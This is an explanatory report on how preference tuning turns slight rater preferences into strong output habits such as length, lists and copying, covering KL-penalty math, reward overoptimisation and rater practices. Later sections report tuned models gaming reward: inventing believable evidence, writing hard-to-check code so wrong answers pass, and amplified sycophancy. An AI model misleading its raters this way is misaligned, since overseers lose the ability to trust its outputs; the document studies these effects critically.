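### From a small skew to a strong correlation

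The preference data itself leaned only slightly towards length. A rule that always picks the longer answer would match the recorded preference in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. But when Singhal and colleagues took eight answers to the same prompt and compared their lengths with their scores, the correlations were 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 a perfect one.)

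The dataset with the smallest skew produced the strongest correlation, so skew alone can't explain the correlation. How much the reward model learned besides length also matters. On WebGPT, the reward model predicted the preferred answer 61.5% of the time, less than six points better than always picking the longer answer. On RLCD, it reached 80%, about 17 points better than that rule.

The team followed each training pair over several passes through the data to see where the dependence on length arose. For most pairs, the two scores stayed nearly equal, meaning that the reward model never learned to tell the answers apart. The pairs it predicted confidently and correctly were mostly those in which raters had preferred the longer answer, while its confident mistakes were mostly on pairs in which they had preferred the shorter one. If raters' reasons are varied and hard to detect, a simple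 cue such as length can dominate the scores even though it explains few of the choices. The team's attempts to stop outputs from growing usually still left them longer than the baseline's.

The same team trained a reward model on judgements of harmlessness. Its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and tuning on them did not make outputs longer. Refusals are short and often harmless, so short answers win many of those comparisons. As with the reward for factual consistency, adding content could lower the score and did little to raise it.

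Later reward models' scores still depend somewhat on length. *One Bias After Another*, a 2026 study, reports correlations of about 0.27 to 0.47 between score and length, including for models trained to have no length bias. These are rank correlations across many prompts, so they aren't directly comparable with the 2023 figures.

The skew may also be greater when the rater is a language model. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian* and four models judge the results. The longer summary won about 74% of the pairs that had a winner, whereas OpenAI's human raters had chosen the longer of two baseline Reddit summaries only 57% of the time. But the two summaries in each *Guardian* pair came from different models, and the wordier model may also have been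 the better one. After the team made every model revise its summaries to a tenth of the article's length, the average gap between winner and loser fell from 13 or 14 words to about one, and the longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%. The team did not compare the judges with people, so we can't tell from this study how much of the original 74% was a mistake.

### Longer outputs without a separate reward model

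*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) found that DPO can push outputs beyond the lengths in its training data, even though it takes no fresh samples from the policy during training. In the Reddit data, preferred summaries averaged 37.9 tokens and rejected ones 35.2, a gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation. A 2.8-billion-parameter model tuned on these pairs with DPO wrote summaries about twice as long on average, well outside the range of its training data. Lowering β, which gives the policy more freedom to move away from its baseline, made the summaries longer.

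Singhal and colleagues also saw answers grow longer with DPO on their own datasets, although the increases were smaller than with PPO. Lengths rose from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD.

Park and colleagues looked for the cause in the reward that a DPO policy implies, which depends on how much more probable the policy makes a text than the baseline does. On the human comparisons, this implied reward had little or no relationship with length. On texts the policy wrote, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in implied reward (a correlation of about 0.55 to 0.68). A check on the training data would therefore not have revealed the problem. They conclude that DPO policies, like PPO policies, exploit the errors a reward makes on texts outside the data it was fitted to.

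But some of that correlation comes from how the measure is calculated. The implied reward is a sum over tokens, and the average token in a policy's own output adds a positive amount, because the policy tends to choose tokens that training made more probable. Longer samples therefore tend to get higher totals even from a policy that doesn't favor length. The doubling in summary length doesn't depend on this measure, so it is the firmer result.

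In a separate run on conversations with an assistant, replies grew to almost twice the baseline's length within the first tenth of a pass through the data, and the win rate peaked at the same point. Park and colleagues suspect that the policy learned length first because it was easy to learn, and that GPT-4, their judge, scored the longer replies higher. Training with a length penalty improved the win rate more slowly but finished with a higher one.

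The form of the feedback may also affect output length. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) compares several training methods that used the same reward model, whose developers had tried to remove its length bias. DPO and a related method, which turn the scores into preferred and rejected labels, still showed a trend towards longer outputs. The trend was much weaker in methods that used the scores directly. A label records which output scored higher but not by how much, so converting scores to labels could lose part of the reward model's correction for length.

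### When extra length is information

Human judgements of the original Reddit summaries give length a smaller role than Singhal and colleagues' figures do. To control for length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a model of this form to their raters' choices:

log-odds that A beats B = q_A − q_B + γ log( length of A / length of B )

Each q measures how good one policy's summaries are, and γ measures how much relative length affects the choice. Setting the two lengths equal makes the last term zero and gives the predicted result for summaries of the same length. This adjustment lowered the tuned models' win rate against the Reddit authors by about 5 points, but the 6.7B model still won about 65% of the time. Differences in length explained about a third of its advantage over the supervised baseline, and it beat that baseline at every length the team examined.

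A third is far less than the 98% that length appears to explain on WebGPT, but the first figure is based on people's choices and the second on a reward model's scores. A policy can raise its score through length while also improving in ways that barely affect that score. The Reddit summaries were limited to 48 tokens, which left little room for padding, while the WebGPT answers could more than double in length. OpenAI had also trained its raters closely and checked their agreement with its researchers.

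The news summaries in the OpenAI project give a second estimate of how much of the improvement length could explain. After tuning, the 6.7B model's average summary was 48 characters longer, and its overall rating rose from 4.41 to 5.25 out of 7. An extra 100 characters was associated with a rating 0.38 points higher among the baseline's summaries and 0.87 points higher among the tuned model's. At those rates, 48 characters would account for 0.18 to 0.42 points, or roughly a fifth to a half of the improvement.

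These rates also suggest that extra length helps most when a summary is very short. The tuned model's news summaries were little more than half as long as the human-written highlights, and longer ones were rated much higher. Among the highlights, which averaged 314 characters, an extra 100 characters went with a rating only 0.14 points higher. A very short summary of a news article leaves out something that most readers would want, so another clause is likely to help. Extra text adds less once a summary covers the main points. Length can also make a weak method look better than it is. Raters gave the first three sentences of an article 6.23, well above the 5.54 for the human-written highlights. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that those sentences would be rated 5.68 at the highlights' length, which removes about four fifths of the difference.

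Treating all length as bias can therefore make a reward model less accurate. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes an experiment in which Bu and colleagues used two methods to weaken the link between reward and length. Both methods lowered the reward model's overall accuracy. On prompts where length mattered and people preferred the longer answer, its failure rate more than doubled.

Some recent work scores a summary by what another model can do with it, instead of asking a rater how long it should be. *SUMONE* (2026) trains a summariser for the memory of AI agents and rewards it when a second model can reconstruct hidden parts of the original record from the summary. Its designers expected this reward to favour very long summaries, since the best way to preserve a record is to repeat most of it, so they added a length penalty. *Scaling Up Efficient Small Language Models Serving and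 Deployment* (2025) describes a job-search system that similarly combines a length penalty with the score of the model that matches jobs to searches. A penalty that applied at every length shortened the job summaries and possibly made matching worse, but it worked better when the developers wanted extreme compression.

*Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) describes a summariser that condenses a model's unfinished work on competition mathematics so that the model can continue from the summary. The full reward is high when the model continues much as it would have from the complete working, and it includes a length penalty. To check whether shorter summaries alone explained the improvement, the researchers examined a summariser trained with the length penalty. Its summaries had a median of 139 tokens and almost never reached the limit,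 but the model working from them solved far fewer problems.

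## How does a slight preference become a strong habit?

Eisenstein and colleagues studied an assistant whose preference data contained lists in about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies. After tuning, about half of the assistant's replies were lists. The equal shares in the data could hide a slight preference for lists. Suppose 8% of replies are lists, and raters choose a list over an ordinary reply 53% of the time. Lists would then make up 8.4% of the preferred replies and 7.6% of the rejected ones, and both figures round to 8%. The training objective can turn a preference this slight into a noticeable habit.

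### The policy that training aims for

Training raises the reward minus the KL penalty. To find the policy that does this best, define a policy π* that reweights the baseline's outputs by their scores:

π*(y|x) = π_baseline(y|x) · e^( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Solving this equation for r and substituting the result into the objective gives:

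average objective = β log Z(x) − β KL( π ‖ π* )

Tuning can't change Z, which depends only on the baseline and the reward model. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when two distributions are identical. The objective is therefore highest when the policy π equals π*.

Now suppose that being a list adds δ to a reply's score, whatever else the reply contains. Every list then gets an extra factor of e^(δ/β), which changes the odds of a list (its probability divided by the probability of anything else):

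odds of a list after tuning = odds before tuning × e^(δ/β)

If the reward model matches the raters' 53:47 split, the bonus δ is ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. With the penalty β at 0.05, the odds of a list grow about elevenfold, from 0.087 to 0.96, so the share of lists rises from 8% to 49%. The table gives the share for other preferences and penalties, starting from the same 8%.

| How raters split between list and ordinary reply | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
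|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| 53:47 | 10% | 22% | 49% |
| 56:44 | 12% | 49% | 92% |
| 62:38 | 19% | 92% | over 99.9% |

The calculation shows only that a preference too small to see in the averages would have been large enough to produce the Google team's result. The match between 49% and that result is not evidence that such a preference caused it, because the 53:47 split is invented and the team did not report how large a bonus its reward models gave to lists.

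The multiplier also equals (53/47)^(1/β), which at β = 0.05 is the raters' odds raised to the 20th power. The 2022 paper *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* treats the baseline as a prior belief about what to write and the reward as evidence that updates it. On this reading, setting β to 0.05 is like counting the same weak evidence 20 times.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, so the power, 1/β, is between 10 and 100. In their example, 80% of people prefer one of two outputs that are equally likely under the baseline. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy produces the preferred output 99.9999% of the time. They expect the same to happen with synonyms, even when people hardly care which word a text uses, but this depends on β. If readers split 51:49 between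 two words that the baseline uses equally often, the preferred word's share rises to only 60% at β = 0.1, but to 98% at β = 0.01.

The same reasoning gives a rough prediction for length. If output lengths follow a bell curve and each extra token adds the same small bonus, the optimal policy's average length rises by about the length gap between preferred and rejected texts in the preference data, divided by β. In the Reddit comparisons that gap was 2.7 tokens, so the formula predicts 27 extra tokens at β = 0.1 and 54 at β = 0.05. Park and colleagues found that DPO, which is designed to reach the same optimum, roughly doubled the length of summaries that had averaged around 36 tokens, an increase broadly in line with the prediction.

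### Where the simple formula breaks down

Researchers can't compare penalties across projects by β alone, because the effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* points out that multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. If two reward models rank every reply identically but one's scores are spread twice as widely, its list bonus doubles to 0.24 and the share of lists reaches 91% instead of 49%. Best-of-N doesn't have this problem, because it uses only the order of the scores.

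The formula also assumes that the list bonus is independent of everything else the reward model scores, but real lists may be more complete or more repetitive. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives a rule that doesn't need this assumption. The paper is about a model's tendency to endorse a user's false beliefs, but the rule covers any feature that a text either has or lacks. The feature becomes more common exactly when the average of e^(r/β) is higher among the baseline's outputs with the feature than among those without it.

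This average can differ greatly from the average reward, because the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest scores. If every ordinary reply scores 0, nine lists in ten score −0.05, and the tenth scores 0.2, lists are slightly worse on average. Yet at β = 0.05 the few high-scoring lists raise the share of lists from 8% to about 33%, while at β = 0.5 the share falls slightly. A style can therefore spread even though the reward model usually scores it lower, and changing the penalty can make it decline instead.

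Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward gaps predict the direction of change. For each prompt, which contained a user's mistake, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. As N grew, best-of-N selection made endorsement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The result is more convincing because the team measured the gaps on one model's responses and ran the selection on another's. They didn't test whether the change was as large as the exponential formula predicts.

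How common a feature is at the start also affects how common it becomes. With the same 53:47 preference and β = 0.05, a feature found in 0.1% of outputs would reach only 1.1%, and one the baseline never produces would stay at zero. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, where the baseline is so lopsided that people's preferences hardly affect the result. This happened in the paper's experiments with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The habits most likely to grow are therefore those the baseline already shows sometimes, such as the Reddit summarisers' requests for advice.

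Finally, training may not reach the optimum. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) showed how to estimate the highest possible reward at each distance from the baseline, using only samples from the baseline. They also tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on the Reddit summaries. Best-of-N came close to the limit, although at the greatest distances it needed nearly 10,000 samples per prompt. PPO, DPO and GRPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, fell well short at every distance tested, even after an extensive search for good settings. A trained policy may therefore write fewer lists than the formula predicts, or more if lists are easier to learn than other ways of raising the score.

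### Which features grow first

Lists use up very little of the divergence that a typical penalty allows. Raising their share from 8% to 49% of replies adds only 0.59 to the KL divergence, and making every reply a list adds 2.5. By comparison, OpenAI's larger final summariser ended at a divergence of 14. An equal shift towards accuracy would add the same amount, but the shift towards lists is probably easier to learn because the same habit works on every prompt, whereas accuracy requires different words for every post.

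Preference data also influences which habits emerge. *DCRM* (2025) compared how preferred and rejected responses differed in several datasets with how a model's outputs changed after training on those datasets. The more prominent a kind of difference was in the pairs, the more of it the model generally picked up, whether or not the difference was relevant. The list example suggests that this way of predicting habits can miss some, since a preference that barely shows in the averages can still have a large effect.

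A model's size may also matter. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) examined how preference tuning changes features inside the network that researchers can label with a concept. In a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, tuning most strongly amplified features for style and document structure, including some that control punctuation such as em dashes. In the 9-billion-parameter version, style was less prominent among the top features, though formatting still appeared. Two models are weak evidence about the effect of size, but the result fits the idea that a less capable network relies more on simple cues.

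### When more reward makes the output worse

The exponential formula gives the policy that is best by the reward model's scores, so we can't use it to predict whether people would like the result. OpenAI's Reddit project had shown that, with enough optimisation, they stop liking it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the turning point more carefully. Asking people to judge enough outputs would have been too expensive, so the team used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on its labels. The team then optimised outputs against the smaller models and scored them with the gold model.

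The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the curves (a and b are constants fitted to each reward model):

best-of-N: gold score = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b·log d)

For best-of-N, the score peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance, or over seven times the KL divergence. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so a policy could move farther before its outputs got worse. The team chose the best-of-N formula from experiments with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

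Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate two reasons for the fall. Longer answers may really be better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns that longer is always better, and the policy then writes answers so long that this stops being true. Alternatively, informative answers may just happen to be long, so the reward model favors length even though adding length without information never helped. The first error lowers quality only after the policy has moved some distance from the baseline, so early tests can miss it, while the second wastes effort from the start.

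The experiment probably understates the problem for style. The gold model learned from human choices, so if it overrated long answers, the experiment counted their extra length as quality. The paper acknowledges that its setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want.

The same rise and fall occurs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tuned models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit comparisons. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β, and GPT-4 judged the summaries against those in the dataset. Quality peaked at a moderate distance from the baseline and then fell. With weak penalties, the best summaries often came after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The reinforcement learning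 formula fitted the win rates well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted them about equally well, so the formula's good fit is little evidence of what causes the curve.

DPO's loss allows this because it constrains only the texts that appear in the comparisons. Suppose the baseline is equally likely to write either of two summaries, and one rater prefers the first while another prefers the second. A policy minimises the loss if it writes each of them half the time, but also if it writes each of them 1% of the time and spends the other 98% on a third summary that nobody has judged. In a small artificial task, the team confirmed that all three methods moved probability onto sequences outside the preference data.

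More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far from the baseline a given amount of data allows a policy to move. In their theory, the greatest possible improvement grows roughly as:

improvement ∝ √( min( log M, K ) )

Once the KL divergence exceeds about the log of the number of comparisons, increasing it further brings no improvement and risks over-optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons raise that limit by only about 2.3, and doubling the limit requires squaring the number of comparisons. The team tested the formula using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of the raters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

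The theory treats the quality of each response as independent of the others, so it doesn't account for features that many responses share, such as length. It predicts how far a policy can usefully move, but not which habits will strengthen as it moves. If raters really do prefer lists, more data would give a more precise estimate of that preference but wouldn't remove it.

### Errors that every reward model shares

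Averaging several reward models did not stop the growth of lists and length in the Google experiments. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula to show why. If J reward models each make errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the error of their average score has this variance:

variance = σ² · ( 1/J + ρ·(J − 1)/J )

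If reward models have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, averaging five of them lowers the variance to 60% of a single model's. Averaging a hundred lowers it only to 50.5%, which is slightly higher than the 50% from averaging two independent models.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that a shared error can't be detected from the scores alone. If every reward model overrates lists by 0.12, the scores are the same as if lists really were 0.12 better. Detecting the error requires an outside measure of quality, and another language model may not be independent enough to provide one.

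Any remaining error in the scores does more harm when best-of-N chooses among more outputs. Best-of-N picks the output with the highest average score, and the upper bound on how much that score overstates the output's quality grows with √(log N). The bound is 2.9 times the spread of the errors in the average score at N = 64, and 3.7 times at N = 1,000.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as the number of reward models grows, the tuned policy approaches one tuned on their long-run average, including any bias they share. That bias goes into the exponent, so if every model gave lists a bonus of 0.12, the odds of a list would still be multiplied by 11 at β = 0.05 and by 122 at β = 0.025.

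### Does a stronger penalty remove the habit?

In the formula, a stronger penalty weakens the habit but never removes it, because e^(δ/β) is greater than 1 for any positive bonus. A stronger penalty also weakens the improvements that developers want. At β = 0.5, the 53:47 preference for lists has almost no effect, but even a clear 62:38 preference for a real improvement raises its share from 8% to only 19%.

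Gao and colleagues' experiments suggest that the penalty mainly determines where training stops. In their reinforcement learning runs, the gold score depended on how far the policy had moved from the baseline, whatever the penalty. At a given distance, policies tuned with a penalty scored higher on the smaller reward model but not measurably higher on the gold model. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, developers could get much the same outputs by stopping an unpenalised run early.

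Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether a KL penalty prevents extreme failures depends on how common very large reward errors are. If these errors are rare enough, loosening the penalty can let true quality keep rising, but if they are too common, a policy can earn an enormous reward while being no better than the baseline, even with the penalty. Large errors appeared to be rare enough in the reward models they tested, which suggests that extreme failures are less of a concern. However, a small, steady bonus for lists can still change half of a model's replies without any large reward errors.

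A tighter limit on how far a model can move from its baseline may even give simple features a bigger part in the change that remains. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well the length of a DPO policy's texts explained its implied reward. Length explained more of the reward in the smallest model, and more in models of every size when the penalty kept them close to the baseline. The result for size is uncertain because the smallest model also moved much farther from its baseline. The implied reward is a sum over tokens, so moving farther can by itself strengthen the link with length. This effect should weaken the link under a strong penalty, but the team found the opposite. They suggest that a policy with little room to change relies on the simplest features available. Adding a correction for length changed the trade-off between distance from the baseline and quality, but the summaries still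 got worse when training went too far.

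## What do raters and their instructions contribute?

The calculation of how a habit spreads starts from the share of raters who prefer one style to another, which depends on who the raters are, what their instructions ask for and how much they can check in the time they have. OpenAI trained summarisers on human feedback in two projects, in 2019 and 2020, and six researchers worked on both. Between the projects, the researchers changed how the raters worked because they had concluded that the first group of raters was rewarding the wrong thing.

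### Why the raters of 2019 favoured copying

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues tuned a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Contractors working through the data-labelling company Scale AI read each text with four summaries and picked the best. Their instructions for Reddit described a good summary as useful, accurate about the important points and understandable on its own, and a bad summary as containing information that wasn't in the post. The instructions did not mention copying.

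After training on 60,000 of these choices, the summariser copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news. The raters preferred its summaries to ones written by people in 96% of Reddit comparisons and 84% of news comparisons. But they preferred the first three sentences of the source to the summariser's output 55% of the time on Reddit and 60% on news.

Copying did make the summaries more accurate. The researchers read 30 summaries per dataset from each model and counted the ones whose statements the source supported:

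| Summariser | Accurate on Reddit | Accurate on news |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised baseline | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Supervised baseline, then preference tuning | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Pretrained model, then preference tuning (the copying model) | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

The models that paraphrased more did it badly, often swapping names or merging sentences into false statements. One explanation Ziegler and colleagues give is that copying was the easiest way to be accurate. The pretrained model sometimes copied, its copied summaries were accurate, and training reinforced them.

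They point out that this doesn't explain why raters so strongly preferred copied text to summaries written by people. Their other explanation is that copying is very easy to check. A rater can match a sentence to the article at a glance, but has to understand both texts to judge a paraphrase, so raters who mainly looked for copying could work fast. The researchers didn't measure how many raters did this, but they found that a rater and a researcher picked the same summary out of four only 38% of the time, compared with 46% for two raters and 61% for two researchers. This is consistent with raters sharing a standard of their own, but the first two figures have margins of 5 and 2 points, so the gap between them could be noise.

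The project's design also made bad ratings hard to catch in time. Raters received new summaries throughout training, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times. By the time Scale identified a careless rater, some of that person's choices had often already influenced the reward model.

### What OpenAI changed in 2020

Stiennon and colleagues stopped collecting judgements during training. They sent raters a large batch of comparisons, retrained on all the judgements collected so far, and then sent the next batch, which left time to check the work.

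The researchers also began by comparing many summaries themselves and arguing over their disagreements before they wrote any instructions. New raters went through paid training on a shared set of summaries, and for some pairs they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the raters who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. Raters were paid by the hour, so they had less reason to rush. They could ask the researchers questions in a chat room, at office hours and sometimes on video calls.

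Before reading the post, raters wrote a "naive interpretation" of each summary, stating what it appeared to mean. This revealed ambiguities that someone who already knew the story might miss. For example, "My sister told my mum she was moving out" doesn't make clear which woman is leaving. Writing the interpretation first also made it harder to choose a summary just by matching its sentences to the post.

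On a subset of pairs, raters now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more than the 73% at which researchers agreed with each other. These figures aren't directly comparable with the ones from 2019, because guessing is right half the time with two summaries and a quarter of the time with four. A simple correction is to ask how far agreement gets from chance (0) towards perfection (1):

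| | 2019, best of four | 2020, better of two |
|---|---|---|
| Rater and researcher | 38%, or 0.17 | 77%, or 0.54 |
| Two researchers | 61%, or 0.48 | 73%, or 0.46 |

By this measure, the researchers were about as consistent as before, but the raters agreed with them much more. The 77% comes from pairs written by one small supervised model. Stiennon and colleagues estimate 73% over the whole training set, which is still 0.46 after correcting for chance.

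Stiennon and colleagues define the task as writing summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments". They trained the raters to choose as the researchers would, so high agreement doesn't mean that the raters had become neutral. The training helped the reward model learn the researchers' taste more faithfully.

The clearest sign that the raters' standards had changed comes from their judgements of text that no tuned model wrote. In 2019, raters preferred the opening sentences of a Reddit post to the poster's own summary 97% of the time. In 2020, such openings did poorly with raters. The team had filtered the Reddit data in the meantime, so the posters' summaries may also have been better, but filtering is unlikely to explain the whole reversal. On news, the trained raters still scored an article's first three sentences above the human-written highlights, and when the researchers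 checked these ratings themselves, they generally agreed. Preferring copied text was reasonable there because news articles put the main facts first.

It is much less certain that the 2020 summarisers copied less because of better ratings. Ziegler and colleagues also tuned a policy that started from the supervised baseline, as all the 2020 policies did. It copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news, with the same raters and instructions as the heavy copier. Those raters preferred the heavy copier to this policy in 80% of Reddit comparisons and 74% of news comparisons. Despite their strong preference for copied text, a policy that rarely copied at the start still copied far less than the heavy copier after tuning. The 2020 models were also larger. Together, the two projects suggest that raters affect copying, but they can't show how much.

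### The six criteria

The instructions for comparing Reddit summaries in 2020 listed six criteria:

1. Essence: the summary represents the post well.
2. Clarity: it is easy to read and expresses its ideas clearly.
3. Accuracy: its information matches the post's.
4. Purpose: it serves the same purpose as the post.
5. Conciseness: it is short and to the point.
6. Style: it is written in the same style as the post.

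Criteria nearer the top of the list counted for more, but Stiennon and colleagues set no exact weights and expected raters to learn the trade-offs from practice and feedback.

The purpose and style criteria together come close to requiring a summary in the poster's own voice. For the woman who lent her brother $800, "Should I bring it up at dinner?" makes the same request as her post, whereas "A woman asks whether to mention an unpaid loan at dinner" only describes it. The guidance for rating coverage was even more explicit, giving asking for advice as an example of a purpose that a summary should match. The style criterion favours "I" over "a woman" because the post is in the first person. The criteria therefore favoured this part of the voice directly, rather than producing it as a side effect, and raters mostly had to preserve it because the supervised baseline already had it.

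Because the list puts essence first and conciseness fifth, a rater who follows it should usually accept a longer summary if the extra words add an important fact. The instructions therefore justify some of the growth in length, but not padding, which makes a summary less concise without adding to its essence.

For news articles, the team told raters to care less about whether a summary matched the article's intent and how smoothly its sentences flowed. Raters used these instructions only for evaluation. The policies learned only from Reddit comparisons, so the news instructions can't have caused the third-person voice of their news summaries.

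### Confident wording hides errors

Careful instructions don't guarantee that raters will notice what matters. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to judge news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers from several language models. One group marked each output for ten kinds of error, such as repetition, irrelevance and false statements. A different group scored the overall quality of each output from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most, while false statements and misrepresentations of the prompt lowered it much less.

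The team then added hidden instructions that told the models to write in a particular manner. Crowdworkers looked for errors in the results, and the three researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves. The table shows how often each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

| Hidden instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
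| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use short words and simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use long words and technical terms | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowdworkers marked factual errors in cautious outputs at more than half the researchers' rate, but in assertive outputs at only about a tenth of it. Assertive outputs had the fewest errors according to the crowdworkers and nearly the most according to the researchers. Complex wording had no such effect on factual errors. The researchers' sample has only about 60 outputs per row, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is roughly eight outputs, and Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own ratings aren't strictly unbiased. The crowdworkers rated more outputs, and their error figures fell by two thirds between cautious and assertive wording while the researchers' figures rose.

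Limited time was probably a large part of the reason, since checking facts takes longer than noticing tone. Crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They received £0.60 for checking a pair of outputs, and median pay came to more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker probably spent less than three minutes checking two texts for a list of possible errors.

Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, and complexity at 0.53. These correlations don't show that people reward a confident tone, because good answers may sound more confident. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had tuned with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same quality score. They call this preliminary because the models differed in many other ways. Still, ratings like these could train a reward model to score confident wording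 higher, while giving it little information about which confident statements are false.

The study also has some evidence that instructions change what raters value. People who had just worked through the error list gave overall scores that tracked the errors more closely than the scores of people who had rated only quality. Hosking and colleagues conclude that the list primed them. But the people who used the list supplied both the error marks and the scores, so anyone who missed an error wouldn't have lowered the score for it either. That alone would make the marks and scores agree more closely.

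### Outputs that convince without being correct

If raters miss errors in confident text, a model trained on their judgements might learn to write text whose errors they miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with two 7-billion-parameter models. One answered questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult a passage of about 5,000 tokens. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The team compared the judgements with the known correct answers on 250 questions per task.

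| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong outputs accepted as correct, before and after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Questions; judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Questions; general votes between chatbots | 9.4 | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Programs; passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. The tuned question-answering model gave more consistent arguments for its wrong answers and invented evidence that raters found more believable. The untuned model also invented evidence, but its arguments sometimes began by supporting one option and ended by supporting the other. The tuned programming model produced code that was harder to read and had fewer helper functions, so the students relied on a few tests of their own, which the wrong programs often passed.

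In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll trace much of this result to faults in the training setup. The reward model for the question-answering task was given the question, the two options and an argument, but not the story, so it could not distinguish a true argument from a plausible one. The policy received a story cut so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. When they reran the original code, the tuned model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

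They then repeated the version based on general votes, but gave both models the full story, used a newer policy model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the new model but again withheld part of the story, accuracy barely rose above chance, so access to the full story made most of the difference. They didn't rerun the task-specific version, the human study or the programming task, where the setup had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

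The original human results still show that people accepted more wrong answers from these particular tuned models, but they are poor evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect. When a model has no access to the facts and its reward is computed without them, training can improve little except how the model argues. Hurried raters create a milder version of the same problem, because they could check the facts but often don't.

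### Written rubrics and AI raters

Many developers now use a language model as the rater and give it a rubric, a written list of criteria to judge by. Whoever writes the rubric then chooses the style, which was previously left to the raters' habits.

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, trained K2, a model it released in 2025, partly by having it compare pairs of its own outputs against several rubrics. This method was used for tasks without checkable answers, such as creative writing. One rubric favoured clear, relevant answers in brief paragraphs or compact lists over long itemised lists. Another favoured natural conversation with a suitable tone, and a third favoured a neutral manner without flattery or remarks about the user's question. Two stricter rules banned opening compliments and any explanation of why the response was good.

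These rubrics target several habits that preference training tends to strengthen, including the use of lists. But Moonshot warns that they may favour confident answers even when a question is ambiguous or subjective, because they reward a single clear recommendation and penalise hedges such as "I might be wrong". Hedging doesn't appear in the two published rules, so either the full instructions went further or K2, as a judge, applied the ban on self-assessment broadly. The human raters in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues didn't notice confidently stated errors. K2's rubrics could have a similar effect by design, as a trade-off for answers that get to the point.

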